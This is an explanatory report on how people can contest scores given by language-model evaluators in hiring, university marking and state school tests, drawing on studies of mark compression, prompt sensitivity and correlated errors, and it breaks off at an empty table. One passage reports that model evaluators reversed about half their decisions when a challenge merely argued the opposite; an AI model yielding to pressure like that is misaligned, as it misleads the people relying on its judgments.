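# Contesting the Judgments of Language Models That Grade, Screen and Assess People

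## What contesting a language model's judgment involves

Large language models are computer programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that produce text in response to written instructions. A *model evaluator* is any large language model that an institution uses to score, rank, classify or screen a person's work, application, claim or post. University staff have begun to try such models for marking essays. Employers use them to score and rank job applications. Benefit agencies can use them to help decide a claim or to write the letter that explains a refusal. Online platforms use them to label posts as hate speech or incitement, which can lead to the posts' removal. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes this labelling as routine.

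*Contestability* is a person's ability to challenge a past decision about them as wrong and have it corrected. It depends partly on the model and partly on the institution that uses it, which controls what the person learns about the decision and who reviews it.

### From a score to a reversal

In January and February 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms by applying for jobs it had advertised itself. Its *Humanless Resources* describes ten test candidates who sent the same CV to ten identical advertisements for a legal officer. On Talenteria, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of language models, the CV's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes a later round in which the testers told the platform to reject candidates who scored below 6 and send those who scored from 6 to 9 to interview.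 Two legal officer candidates scored under 6, but the platform put them in no category instead of rejecting them.

Suppose, though, that an applicant with this CV applies to an employer whose sorting works. The same facts would get her rejected with a score of 5.5 and interviewed with a score of 7.23. What would have to happen for her to get the 5.5 reversed?

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, drew a sequence of steps from 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The steps are the decision, notice, an explanation, a pathway for objecting, a review and a new outcome. The submissions concerned algorithmic decisions in general and predate the spread of model evaluators, but the sequence fits the applicant's case well.

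To contest a judgment, an applicant first has to know that software scored her and that she may object. If she hears nothing, or gets a standard rejection, she can easily assume that a recruiter read her CV and preferred somebody else. Such tools often act before any recruiter does. In *How are employers automating their recruitment processes*, from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), employers described using various automated tools to score and rank CVs before direct human contact. Privacy International could not establish whether Talenteria would have emailed a rejected candidate, because the trial version lacked that function.

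The candidate then needs reasons for her score. Talenteria produced a short written summary for the recruiter. One summary put a candidate's relevant legal experience at under three years, when a higher score required seven. A candidate could check that against her CV if the recruiter passed the summary on. But the wording of the summaries varied between identical candidates, and the platform didn't show how it turned a CV into a score.

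People also need a place to send an objection and someone who is required to answer it. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many had difficulty with the process. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some users complained that they never got a reply.

The second look is worth little without *human review*, meaning reconsideration by a person who has the authority, information and time to change the result. At the time of the test, a Talenteria recruiter could move a candidate to another folder but could not change the score, so the 5.5 would have stayed on the file for the next recruiter to see. Talenteria (2026) replied that recruiters can now override the score. Putting the objection to the model is a poor substitute for human review. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*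 (2026), model evaluators kept their decisions when asked again neutrally but reversed 49% of them when a challenge argued for the opposite answer. Such a reversal is weak evidence that the first decision was wrong.

The last step is the remedy. For this applicant, it is a place in the interview round, which is only useful while the job is still open. Some of the Australian submissions also asked for compensation, or for decision makers to undo the effects of the wrong decision. Some places, including the European Union and Colorado, require parts of this sequence by law. The burden of proof matters at every step because the employer and its supplier hold nearly all the records. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the system's operator should have to show that the decision was fair.

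### How a model evaluator produces a judgment

A model evaluator receives text that combines instructions, usually a rubric (the criteria for a good essay or a suitable candidate), and the person's work. It returns text giving a score, a label or a ranking, with or without written reasons. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) fully describes one such set-up, in which three models marked 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Each model received one assignment at a time, with no marked examples and no memory of the other assignments. It returned a percentage mark from the university's list of permitted marks and a probability for each mark on that list.

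Inside the model, text comes out in small pieces. At every step the model computes a number z for each possible next piece, and the software turns those numbers into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose that at T = 1 the model gives a mark of 62 a probability of 60%, 65 a probability of 30% and 58 a probability of 10%. The software picks a mark at random using these probabilities, so about four in ten students with this essay would get a mark other than 62. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At T = 0 the software always picks the most likely mark.

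The order of the output matters to anyone relying on the model's reasons. Each piece of text depends only on what came before it, so comments can influence the mark only if the model produces them first. Even then, they may leave out much of what influenced the mark.

A model's judgment often varies between runs even at temperature zero, a setting that ought to make it repeatable. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which studies models that rank other AI systems, the instability at temperature zero ranged from 0.13% for one model to between 5% and 10% for another. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which is closer to the student's situation, three models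 marked fifteen Thai bar-exam answers three times each at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus was effectively repeatable, but GPT-5.4 Pro's marks for the same answer had an average standard deviation of 0.39 points, and 1.16 in the worst case.

The cause is probably how companies host these models. Their servers process many customers' requests in batches, and some models send different pieces of text through different internal components, so tiny differences in the arithmetic can change the result when two options are nearly tied. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives this explanation but also reports a counterexample. When the model DeepSeek-V3.2 marked structured physics questions without seeing the solutions, its average error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 (as a fraction of the marks) at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. This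 should reassure an exam board more than a student, because individual marks can change even when the average error barely does.

The *model version* is the release that produced the judgment. A newer release has different internal numbers and can give a different score for the same CV. Since Privacy International's test, Talenteria has moved to OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Talenteria also releases a new version of its own product about once a month. It lets some customers choose among OpenAI models, so two employers on the same platform may be using different evaluators.

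The *prompt* is the wording of the instructions, including any rubric. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much a judgment changes with that wording when the person's work stays the same. Many wordings are defensible. Corsi and colleagues varied how much of the rubric they included, what they told the model about the usual spread of marks, and whether they asked for a single mark, a mark per criterion or a grade band first. Three options for each gave them 27 prompts for one marking task. Talenteria has made a comparable change in its live product, replacing broad default criteria, such as skills and education, with specific ones that the system extracts from each job description.

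If an applicant objects in the autumn to a score from the spring, nobody can rerun the judgment without a record of the model version, prompt and settings. Talenteria made a similar point in its own defence when it said it could not comment conclusively on the test results without the underlying data and configuration details.

### Contestability, recourse, explanation and appeal

People who object to an automated decision may want different things. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the example of Aisha, whose bank turns down her mortgage application because the automated system finds her debts too high for her income. If the figures are right, she needs to know what she can change. She might pay off a loan and apply again. *Recourse* is this ability to get a different result by changing one's own circumstances, and it assumes the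 original decision was correct. But if the bank has an outdated debt on file, the decision was wrong when the bank made it, and it would be absurd to ask her to pay off another loan. She needs the bank to correct the record and decide again.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes precisely between recourse and contestation. A bank cannot observe whether an applicant will repay, so it estimates the probability from the facts it has on file and refuses her if the estimate does not exceed a threshold it has chosen. Recourse changes the applicant so that she becomes someone who will repay, which raises the estimate. Contestation corrects the decision without changing the applicant. On this account, a refusal is wrong if she would in fact have repaid, or if her true circumstances put her above the threshold but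 the bank's data or model put her below it. Both are errors by the bank's own standards, so she can win without disputing its lending policy.

The account fits a loan better than an essay, because a loan is eventually repaid or not, while no later event shows an essay's true mark. A student contesting a mark therefore has to argue from the criteria and from what competent examiners would say.

An *explanation* is information about why a decision came out as it did. It helps with contesting the decision, but it can be true and still not reveal the error. The bank might truthfully tell Aisha that a higher income would have got her the mortgage, and she would learn nothing about the outdated debt. Huang and Grote propose a remedy for this kind of error that is much simpler than any explanation, which is to show applicants the record and ask whether it is correct. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt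 goes further for language models, arguing that contestability in court should extend beyond an account of how the model generated its output to scientific testing of whether that output matches the world.

An *appeal* is a formal procedure for asking someone to reconsider a decision. The request may go to the body that made the decision (internal review) or to a separate one such as an ombudsman, tribunal or court (external review). Contestability includes more than appeals. The rejected legal officer could have a right of appeal and never use it because nobody told her about the score. Huang and Grote also distinguish the evidence that should be enough to open a review, which shows a serious possibility of error, from the stronger evidence that should be needed to overturn a decision, such as proof of false data. Requiring the stronger evidence before a review begins will exclude people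 who are right, since they often need the review to get the proof.

### What differs from older scoring software

Aisha's bank uses conventional software with a fixed list of inputs. The bank can show her the list, and it can change one entry while keeping the others the same to see whether the result changes. A language model assessing an essay or a CV has no such list. Any phrase might affect the result, as might its position or tone, and checking the record for mistakes is little help when the record is the applicant's own prose. The contrast is not absolute, because older essay-scoring programs also had hidden biases. Corsi and colleagues cite research from before language models which found that these programs could match human marks while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary.

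The instructions are also new in that they are written in ordinary language. A recruiter can change the evaluator by typing a sentence, without a programmer and perhaps without leaving a trace. Ordinary language is also open to interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that "qualified" may refer to productivity, leadership or getting on with a team, and that a model will apply one reading and give its result without mentioning the others. In a small example from Privacy International, testers asked candidates which coding languages they knew and entered five as the expected answer. A candidate who listed three of the five, along with Rust and SQL, got one star out of four and "No match", because Java and C# were missing and other languages were present. The software had in effect settled whether the five were a minimum or just examples, which was the employer's decision to make.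 An applicant who contests a result like that has to argue about what the instruction meant, because there is no false fact to point to.

Older software typically gave a number or a short code, while a model evaluator can give paragraphs of fluent reasons. Fluency is no evidence that an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it names what caused the decision. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) starts from the strong claim that language models are too opaque for their outputs to be explained faithfully. Separately, an explanation has *recourse validity* if changing what it cites can reverse the decision. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three models rated 84% to 89% of explanations for denied requests 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. Those ratings were only slightly better than chance at identifying the explanations whose advice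 would have reversed the denial, so a claimant could act on an explanation rated correct and still be denied.

Finally, many institutions can use the same model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that systems built on the same few models may all resolve a disputed term in the same way. An applicant whom one employer's software marks down for an unusual career may get the same low score from the same model at the next employer. Winning her case against the first employer changes only that result. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* distinguishes this local contestation from global contestation, which changes the general criteria and so affects later cases too. With a model evaluator, responsibility for those criteria is divided among the employer, who writes the job description, the platform, which writes the prompt, and the developer, which trains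 the model. Talenteria says employers remain responsible for their recruitment decisions, but an employer can't retrain OpenAI's model.

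## Marking 761 university assignments with three models

Researchers can measure how often a model evaluator is wrong by comparing its marks on university assignments with the marks academic staff gave. Corsi and colleagues took 761 assignments that staff had marked for real degrees at the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham, and in March 2026 had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them again.

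### The assignments and the prompts

Cambridge supplied 133 examination essays. Manchester Metropolitan supplied 456 pieces of coursework and Nottingham 172, including essays, research reports and case studies. UK universities mark out of 100. A mark of 70 or more is a first, the 60s are an upper second, the 50s a lower second, the 40s a third, and anything lower is a fail. Staff can use only certain marks within each class. In the 60s, for example, all three universities allow only 62, 65 and 68.

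Students volunteered the assignments. Scottish Legal News' *AI grading risks ‘homogenised’ university marking, Cambridge study warns* puts the number of students at 125, or about six assignments each. The study calculates its margins of error as if assignments by the same student were independent, so the margins are probably somewhat too narrow.

The researchers set aside a fifth of the assignments (153) as a calibration set, on which they tried out their 27 prompts. The prompts combined these versions of the three ingredients:

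| Ingredient | Versions |
|---|---|
| Rubric | None; one line per degree class, with the names of the criteria; the university's full rubric |
| Information about marks | None; the share of earlier work in each class; the same, with a warning that language models crowd their marks toward the middle |
| Method | Give a mark directly; judge each criterion first; choose the degree class first |

For each model, they chose the prompt with the smallest error on the calibration set, then used it to mark the remaining 608 assignments, the held-out test set. With 27 prompts to choose from, one will do well on a given set of assignments partly by chance, so its accuracy has to be measured on assignments that weren't used to choose it.

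### Agreement with the human marks

The study's main measure is *quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK), which compares the disagreement between two markers with the disagreement that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The measure weights each disagreement by the square of how many steps apart the two marks are on the list of marks, so a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance, meaning the agreement expected if each marker kept the same overall mix of marks but assigned them at random.

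Suppose staff give three essays 55, four essays 65 and three essays 75. A machine that gives all ten essays 65 is never off by more than one step, but its QWK is 0 because it does not distinguish between the essays. If it instead correctly gives one of the weak essays 55 and one of the strong ones 75, its QWK rises to 0.5, although four of the ten marks are still wrong.

The table shows the best result at each university from any single model or combination of models. Rank correlation measures only whether the machine and the staff put the assignments in the same order.

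| University | Test assignments | QWK | Rank correlation | Same degree class as staff | Average error in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.616 | 0.68 | 63% | 5.0 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.420 | 0.48 | 57% | 5.1 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.345 | 0.43 | 37% | 8.3 |

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a convention in which a QWK of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is good. Each of the three universities falls into a different category.

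Human markers don't agree perfectly either. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of a UK psychology degree in which the marks of first and second markers correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93 on compulsory units, and lower on some optional ones. An older study of examination answers found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72. These figures are best compared with the rank correlations in the table, because a correlation ignores any constant difference between markers, such as one marker giving everybody ten points less. By this measure, the models did about as well on the Cambridge assignments as some pairs of human markers, while their results were at the bottom of the human range for Nottingham and below it for Manchester Metropolitan. The comparison is rough, because the human figures are decades old and come from other courses. Each of the 761 assignments had a single agreed mark, so nobody knows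 how well two members of staff would have agreed on them.

The average error at Manchester Metropolitan exceeded Cambridge's by 3.1 marks. Only 0.4 of that is explained by Manchester Metropolitan's wider spread of marks, which raised the error because the models did badly on very good and very weak work everywhere. Even among assignments that staff had placed in the 60s, the error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The assignments may have been harder for a model to judge, the local marking conventions may have been different, or the human marks may have been less consistent, but the study does not show which. Whatever the cause, a university that defends its marking software by citing results from another university has not shown much about how well the software marks its own students' work.

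### No prompt was best everywhere

The researchers compared prompts by *root-mean-square error*, an average that gives extra weight to large errors. Across the 27 prompts, it ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks for Gemini, 10.5 to 11.7 for Claude and 8.8 to 9.5 for GPT. The wording therefore mattered most for Gemini, changing the error by up to 3.3 marks, a third of a degree class, and least for GPT, changing it by up to 0.7 marks.

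The full rubric did not help any of the models. It raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks compared with no rubric, and made practically no difference to the other two. The most accurate prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric, and GPT's contained only the one-line version. This complicates appeals, because a student who contests a mark will normally argue from the published criteria, and the most accurate set-up may be one in which the model never received them.

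The finding may not hold for other kinds of writing. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested freely downloadable models on large public essay collections. When the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave American school essays a single overall score, a detailed rubric raised its QWK from 0.53 to 0.60. When it scored English learners' essays separately on six traits, the detailed rubric lowered its QWK from 0.32 to 0.24.

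Telling the model how earlier marks were distributed cut the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini. It did not change GPT's accuracy, and it lowered GPT's marks, which were already too low, by 0.9. The warning about marks crowding toward the middle improved no model and made Claude slightly worse.

A prompt that did well overall could still do poorly at one university. Gemini's best prompt overall came 18th out of 27 at Cambridge, where the best one used the full rubric. Some of this difference is surely noise, as Corsi and colleagues acknowledge, because the Cambridge calibration set had only 27 assignments. But a department with a few dozen marked scripts would have the same problem if it tried to find its own best prompt.

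These figures describe the average error under each prompt, but a student would want to know how far her own mark moves when the wording changes. Two prompts with the same average error can still give her essay different marks. The researchers have published every mark under every prompt, so anyone could work out how often a change of wording changes a student's degree class.

### Compression

All three models showed *compression*, meaning that their marks clustered toward the middle of the scale, raising the marks of weak work and lowering those of strong work. Their average marks were between 59.8 and 62.0. The table gives the average difference between machine and human marks for assignments at different levels.

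| Mark from staff | Machine mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

With an error of that size, an essay that staff marked at 75 would get about 63, an upper second instead of a First. One that staff failed at 38 would get about 50 and pass. When staff marked two assignments ten marks apart, the machine marks were on average only 2.5 to 3 marks apart. Deborah Talmi, one of the study's senior authors, said in a University of Cambridge announcement that grading of this kind "underestimates brilliance".

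Some of the gap at the extremes would appear with any second marker. An essay that got 78 from one lecturer was probably marked somewhat generously that day, so a colleague would on average give it less. The study has no second human marks, so it can't show how much of the 11.9 this explains. But a second lecturer's marks would be about as spread out as the first's, whereas the standard deviation of the models' marks was only 46% to 83% of the human figure, depending on the model and the university.

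A university could try to correct the marks afterwards. Adding 3.9 to each of Claude's marks cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7, because Claude marked too low overall. Adding a constant doesn't fix the compression of marks toward the middle, since it raises weak and strong essays by the same amount. The researchers also tried stretching the marks away from the middle until they matched the human spread. This raised Claude's QWK further, but the average error went back up to 7.6. Stretching enlarges mistakes along with real differences between essays, so an essay wrongly placed a little below average ends up further below it.

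Compression also means that a university would learn about only some of the marking errors from appeals. Students who wrote First-class work and got 63 have a reason to complain, so a record of appeals would show that the system is sometimes too harsh. It would miss the cases where the system is too generous, because students who wrote failing work and got 50 have no reason to appeal.

### Why repetition and averaging do not correct the marks

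An obvious way to check a disputed mark is to run the model again. The researchers had each model mark 165 assignments five times with identical settings. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when every run gives each assignment the same mark, was 0.999 for Gemini, 0.998 for Claude and 0.968 for GPT. Gemini gave the same degree class on all five runs for 99.4% of the assignments, Claude for 98.2% and GPT for 86.7%. GPT therefore gave more than one assignment in eight at least two different classes, which is a real grievance for the students concerned. The rate may differ in an ordinary class because the sample deliberately included many very good and very weak assignments.

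High stability is compatible with large errors because a machine mark has three parts:

machine mark = human mark + systematic error + run-to-run variation

Repeating the run reveals only how much the model's marks vary between runs. If staff gave an essay 75 and the model reliably gives it 63, the systematic error is −12 and five runs will all return 63.

The models' stated confidence did not help identify the bad marks. Asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, Claude gave 62 in more than half of all cases, and its ratings were unrelated to its errors. GPT and Gemini gave very slightly higher ratings when their marks were further from the human mark.

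Another natural remedy is to average several models, much as universities use a second marker. This works when the markers make different mistakes, which then partly cancel. If n markers have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of each pair correlate at r, averaging multiplies the typical error by

√((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

Averaging three markers with unrelated errors (r = 0) would reduce the error to 0.58 of a single marker's, a cut of 42%. The errors of these three models correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, which gives about 0.97, a cut of 3%. The actual cut was close to that, with a root-mean-square error of 9.5 or 9.6 for each model alone and 9.3 for the weighted average. The average was not reliably better than the best single model at any university. Its one advantage was that nobody had to know beforehand which model would be best.

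The models also tended to err in the same direction. All three marked above the human mark, or all three below it, for 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors had been independent. Agreement among the models was highest at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate. Agreement looks weaker on degree class, the measure that students care about most. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, an earlier account of the same project, states that all three models chose the same class for only 56% of submissions.

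Some of the shared errors may come from the human marks. If a lecturer was too harsh and all three models gave a higher mark, the study counts three errors in the same direction, although the lecturer made the mistake. Some of the 63.4% must be cases like this, and Corsi and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate noise in the human marks from real divergence. But it is unlikely that the models are simply right, because they share tendencies that have little to do with the quality of an argument.

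### What the machine marks reward

The researchers measured 33 features of each assignment, such as length, vocabulary range, sentence complexity and number of spelling errors. Human marks correlated reliably with five of these features, and the average machine mark with 20.

Many of the features overlap, so the researchers combined them into six indices and tested how well each predicted the marks. Longer and more informative assignments got higher marks from both staff and models, as did those with a richer vocabulary. The index for sentence complexity and reading difficulty predicted the marks of all three models but had no detectable relation to the human marks. Its effect was small, about a third of a mark per unit of the index. Together with the university, the six indices accounted for 38.5% of the variation in the average of the three models' marks and 32% to 36.5% for individual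 models, compared with 11.1% for the human marks.

The last comparison somewhat overstates the contrast, because human marks contain more random variation. No measure of language could predict that variation, and that alone lowers their percentage. At Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan, most features had a stronger link to the machine marks than to the human ones, but at Nottingham only 14 of the 33 did. These are also correlations, so they don't prove that rewriting an essay in longer sentences would raise its mark.

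Even so, the result matters for fairness, because vocabulary and sentence structure vary with a student's first language and schooling. Kucia and colleagues found that models scored grammar and writing conventions more harshly than human raters did. A student who suspected that the software had penalised her as a second-language writer would need a comparison between groups of students with work of similar quality, which Corsi and colleagues did not make.

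### Other studies of essay scoring

Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of essay scoring with language models from January 2022 to August 2025 and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97, which is almost the whole range from chance agreement to perfect agreement. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old. In 55 of the 65, students were writing to show their command of language. In only seven were they writing to show knowledge of a subject, which is what a psychology degree mostly tests.

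*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the least favourable results. Five models marked 67 Italian master's-level psychology projects, and their marks showed no significant agreement with the human marks. The models used even less of the scale than in the UK study. Their totals out of 30 had standard deviations between 0.57 and 0.80, compared with 2.17 for the human totals. Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 clustered their marks near the top, averaging about 29 against a human average of 26.3. The human marks were also bunched, which makes high agreement hard for any marker.

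In the UK study, every model marked lower than staff on average, by between 0.8 and 4.2 marks depending on the university. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) covers a different paper that found the opposite. A student can't assume that marking software generally marks too low or too high without evidence about the particular system.

The most encouraging results come from narrower tasks. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, tested whether a model could replace one human rater without lowering agreement in the group. They used 631 German answers in economics and medicine, typically a few paragraphs long, which two to five trained raters had already scored. With the best combination of model and prompt, the model could replace a rater for 91 of 103 criteria. A university can run these models on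 its own computers, so student work never has to leave the university. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) also reports close agreement between GPT-5 and a human marker on questions tied to a syllabus, with a concordance of 0.81. Unlike ordinary correlation, this measure also penalises marks that are consistently too high or too low.

Most of the German criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer named the most likely diagnosis. A model has much less room for error on these than when it must weigh a whole essay and pick a number. Such marks are also far easier to contest. A medical student who lost a point for omitting a diagnosis can point to the sentence in which she named it, but no single sentence can show that a psychology student's essay deserved more than 63.

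### The case for machine marking

Students don't always get the careful, consistent human marker with whom critics often compare machine marking. When two markers' results correlate at only 0.47, a student's mark depends heavily on who read the work. Research that Corsi and colleagues cite found that even experienced staff in the same department interpret the criteria differently. A single model with a single prompt would at least apply the same tendencies to everyone's work. Neither agreement nor disagreement with staff proves whether the machine is right. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, makes this point explicitly about agreement. It accepts that there are principled arguments for machine marking under the right safeguards, but finds that the evidence so far doesn't support a general case for it in high-stakes exams.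 Ofqual's rules don't allow AI to be the only marker for the qualifications it regulates, such as GCSEs and A levels.

A weakness of the argument from consistency is that consistent errors add up. Over a degree, a student submits dozens of assignments to many lecturers, some generous and some harsh, and much of the difference evens out in her final result. A model that compresses marks would mark a strong student down on nearly every assignment, and if it also favoured complex sentences, it would favour the same students each time.

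A more promising use leaves the machine mark out of the student's grade. Because a fixed model returns nearly the same mark every time, Corsi and colleagues suggest using it as a reference point to check whether human standards drift between markers or from year to year. OPRAISE describes software that marks alongside a lecturer, with a large difference between them triggering a review. Compression would cause trouble here too, because if a ten-mark difference triggered a review, a large share of the Firsts would be reviewed only because the work was good.

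### What a student could show

A student whose university marked her essay with one of these models, and who believes her 63 should have been a First, can draw good general arguments from the research. Models of this kind have under-marked First-class work by about 12 marks, and their accuracy at one university is little guide to their accuracy at another. She could fairly ask whether her university tested the system on its own assignments, with the same prompt and model version that marked her essay. Models released since March 2026 may do better or worse. If a rerun put her essay in a different degree class, she could also show that her result had depended partly on chance.

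None of this would establish that her essay deserved a First. The average errors come from assignments with a known human mark, and hers has none. A machine mark of 63 could be a First that the model marked too low, a lower second that it marked too high, or an upper second that it marked about right.

In England and Wales she would also face a legal obstacle. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) explains that the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which hears student complaints, can't consider matters of academic judgement. This protects a university's mark only if an expert formed a view of the work. A student can still argue that no expert did, because who or what decided the mark is a question of fact. This may be her best argument, but it isn't easy to prove. In one case an MBA student argued that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation.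 The university denied it, and the adjudicator gave more weight to the marker's account than to the result of an AI-detection tool.

The university couldn't settle the matter by running the model again and getting 63, because a model that is consistently wrong would also return 63. A second model's 63 would add little, because the errors of these models are so closely related. For the same reason, it would add little if the student pasted her essay into a chatbot at home and got 72. Better evidence about a single essay would come from a qualified person who marks it without seeing the first mark, as can happen when school tests are officially rescored.

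## Rescoring machine-marked school tests in Massachusetts and Texas

Massachusetts and Texas use software to mark essays on their state school tests, and in both states people have reread some essays and changed the marks. Neither state describes its software as a large language model, so the error rates of the models that marked university assignments don't apply here. The two cases still show who notices a wrong mark and what it takes to change one, which depend more on the procedure than on the software.

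### The scoring fault in Massachusetts

*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' scores on the state test, the MCAS, did not fit their essays. The teacher told the principal and district leaders, and an assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reported on three essays. Two scores appeared to be off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

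Lowell could raise this before families got full reports in the fall because the state shows districts preliminary results and gives them a period to report problems. The state education department attributed the wrong scores to a temporary technical issue that affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. Its estimate of one or two affected students per district does not seem to match those figures, which average nearly ten essays per district. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department also described a second check of the distribution of scores in randomly selected batches, and said the problem was over by early August.

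People were already scoring 10% of the essays as a check. If the fault affected essays at random, about 140 of the bad scores should have been in that sample. But the sample contained 75,000 essays, so fewer than one in 500 would have had a bad score, and markers disagree far more often than that for ordinary reasons. The teacher in Lowell had a much easier task because there were only a few essays to look at, side by side with their scores.

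Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking one essay in ten might not be enough for a high-stakes test. The rule appears unchanged. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, which the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education updated in late September 2025, still lists a human check of 10% of essays for grades 3 to 8. In grade 10, the software and a person each score every essay once.

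The same page describes software trained on thousands of essays already scored by people, which passes any essay it cannot score to a person. This sounds more like a program built only to score essays than a chatbot given a rubric. The state had been looking into such software since May 2018, according to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019). That was well before anyone marked essays with today's language models.

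### How Texas decides which answers a person reads

Texas began using an automated scoring engine in December 2023 for written answers on its state test, the STAAR. The engine, from Cambium Assessment, first scores every answer written in English. People then score some of these answers without seeing the engine's score, and their scores replace the engine's. People score all answers on the Spanish-language tests.

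The table shows what happened to the 3.2 million reading-test essays from spring 2024. The figures come from the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

| Kind of essay | Who decides the score | Share of essays |
|---|---|---|
| Blank, a refusal, under nine words, mostly copied or repeated, or mostly in Spanish | Nobody: automatic zero | 10% |
| Chosen at random as a check | A person | 9% |
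| Unusual vocabulary, language or scores | A person | 4% |
| Engine has low confidence in its score | A person | 16% |
| All others | The engine | 61% |

The engine's confidence rating estimates how likely its score is to match a human one. The tenth of answers with the lowest ratings are meant to go to human scorers. The actual share was higher because Cambium retrained the engine on that spring's answers and scored everything again, and a low rating from either version sent an answer to a person. Across essays and shorter answers, about 72% of scores came from the software alone.

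In the Texas Education Agency's public guide, *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), flagged answers of these kinds go to human scorers. According to the later technical report, however, six of the nine flags lead to an automatic zero that no person checks. Nearly 16% of third-grade essays received these zeros. Many of the zeros are surely right, but a student who wrongly gets one will have a human read the answer only if somebody asks for a rescore.

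### What the Texas engine is

The engine gives each essay one score for its ideas and another for its spelling, grammar and other conventions. For each score, it combines two models trained to predict the marks human markers would give. The models use measures of syntax, spelling, paragraphing and sentence variety, along with features of the essay's meaning. The technical report calls one model "classical" and does not give the other's type.

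The second model could be a small language model. *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models* (2021), a paper from Cambium, studied such models for marking, and slides from the Florida Department of Education describe training "classical" and "language" models side by side. Neither shows what Texas uses. Lori Rapp, the superintendent in Lewisville, told The Texas Tribune (2024) that districts had not seen the programming in enough detail.

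Even if the Texas scoring program is a language model, it works differently from the models that marked the university assignments. It gives no reasons for its scores, and it takes no written instructions, so nobody can change the scores by rewording a prompt. State officials stress that the program does not "learn" from one response to the next (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*), but this is a weaker distinction, because a chatbot's model that marks essays one at a time doesn't learn between essays either.

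### Requests, fees and deadlines

A Texas parent who doubts a score has to go through the school district. Its testing staff file the request, with a purchase order number, and a person rescores the answer. Under the rules in the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, the district pays $50 unless the score improves. Rescoring can't lower a score. Agency officials told the San Antonio Report that the fee existed before automated scoring. The article says the fee is probably meant to stop districts from sending everything back.

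The deadline can be as big an obstacle as the fee. For tests taken in December 2025, districts could request rescoring from January 15 to January 29, 2026, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). The agency planned to post the results on its online portal for families by January 28. A parent who first saw the score on that date had one day to persuade the district to file a request.

The Dallas school district requested rescores in bulk. Its superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, had told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of students, depending on grade level, were scoring zero on their written answers. The Dallas figures below and the state's 2025 figures come from The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Menchaca.

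| | Rescores requested | Scores raised | Raised share |
|---|---|---|---|
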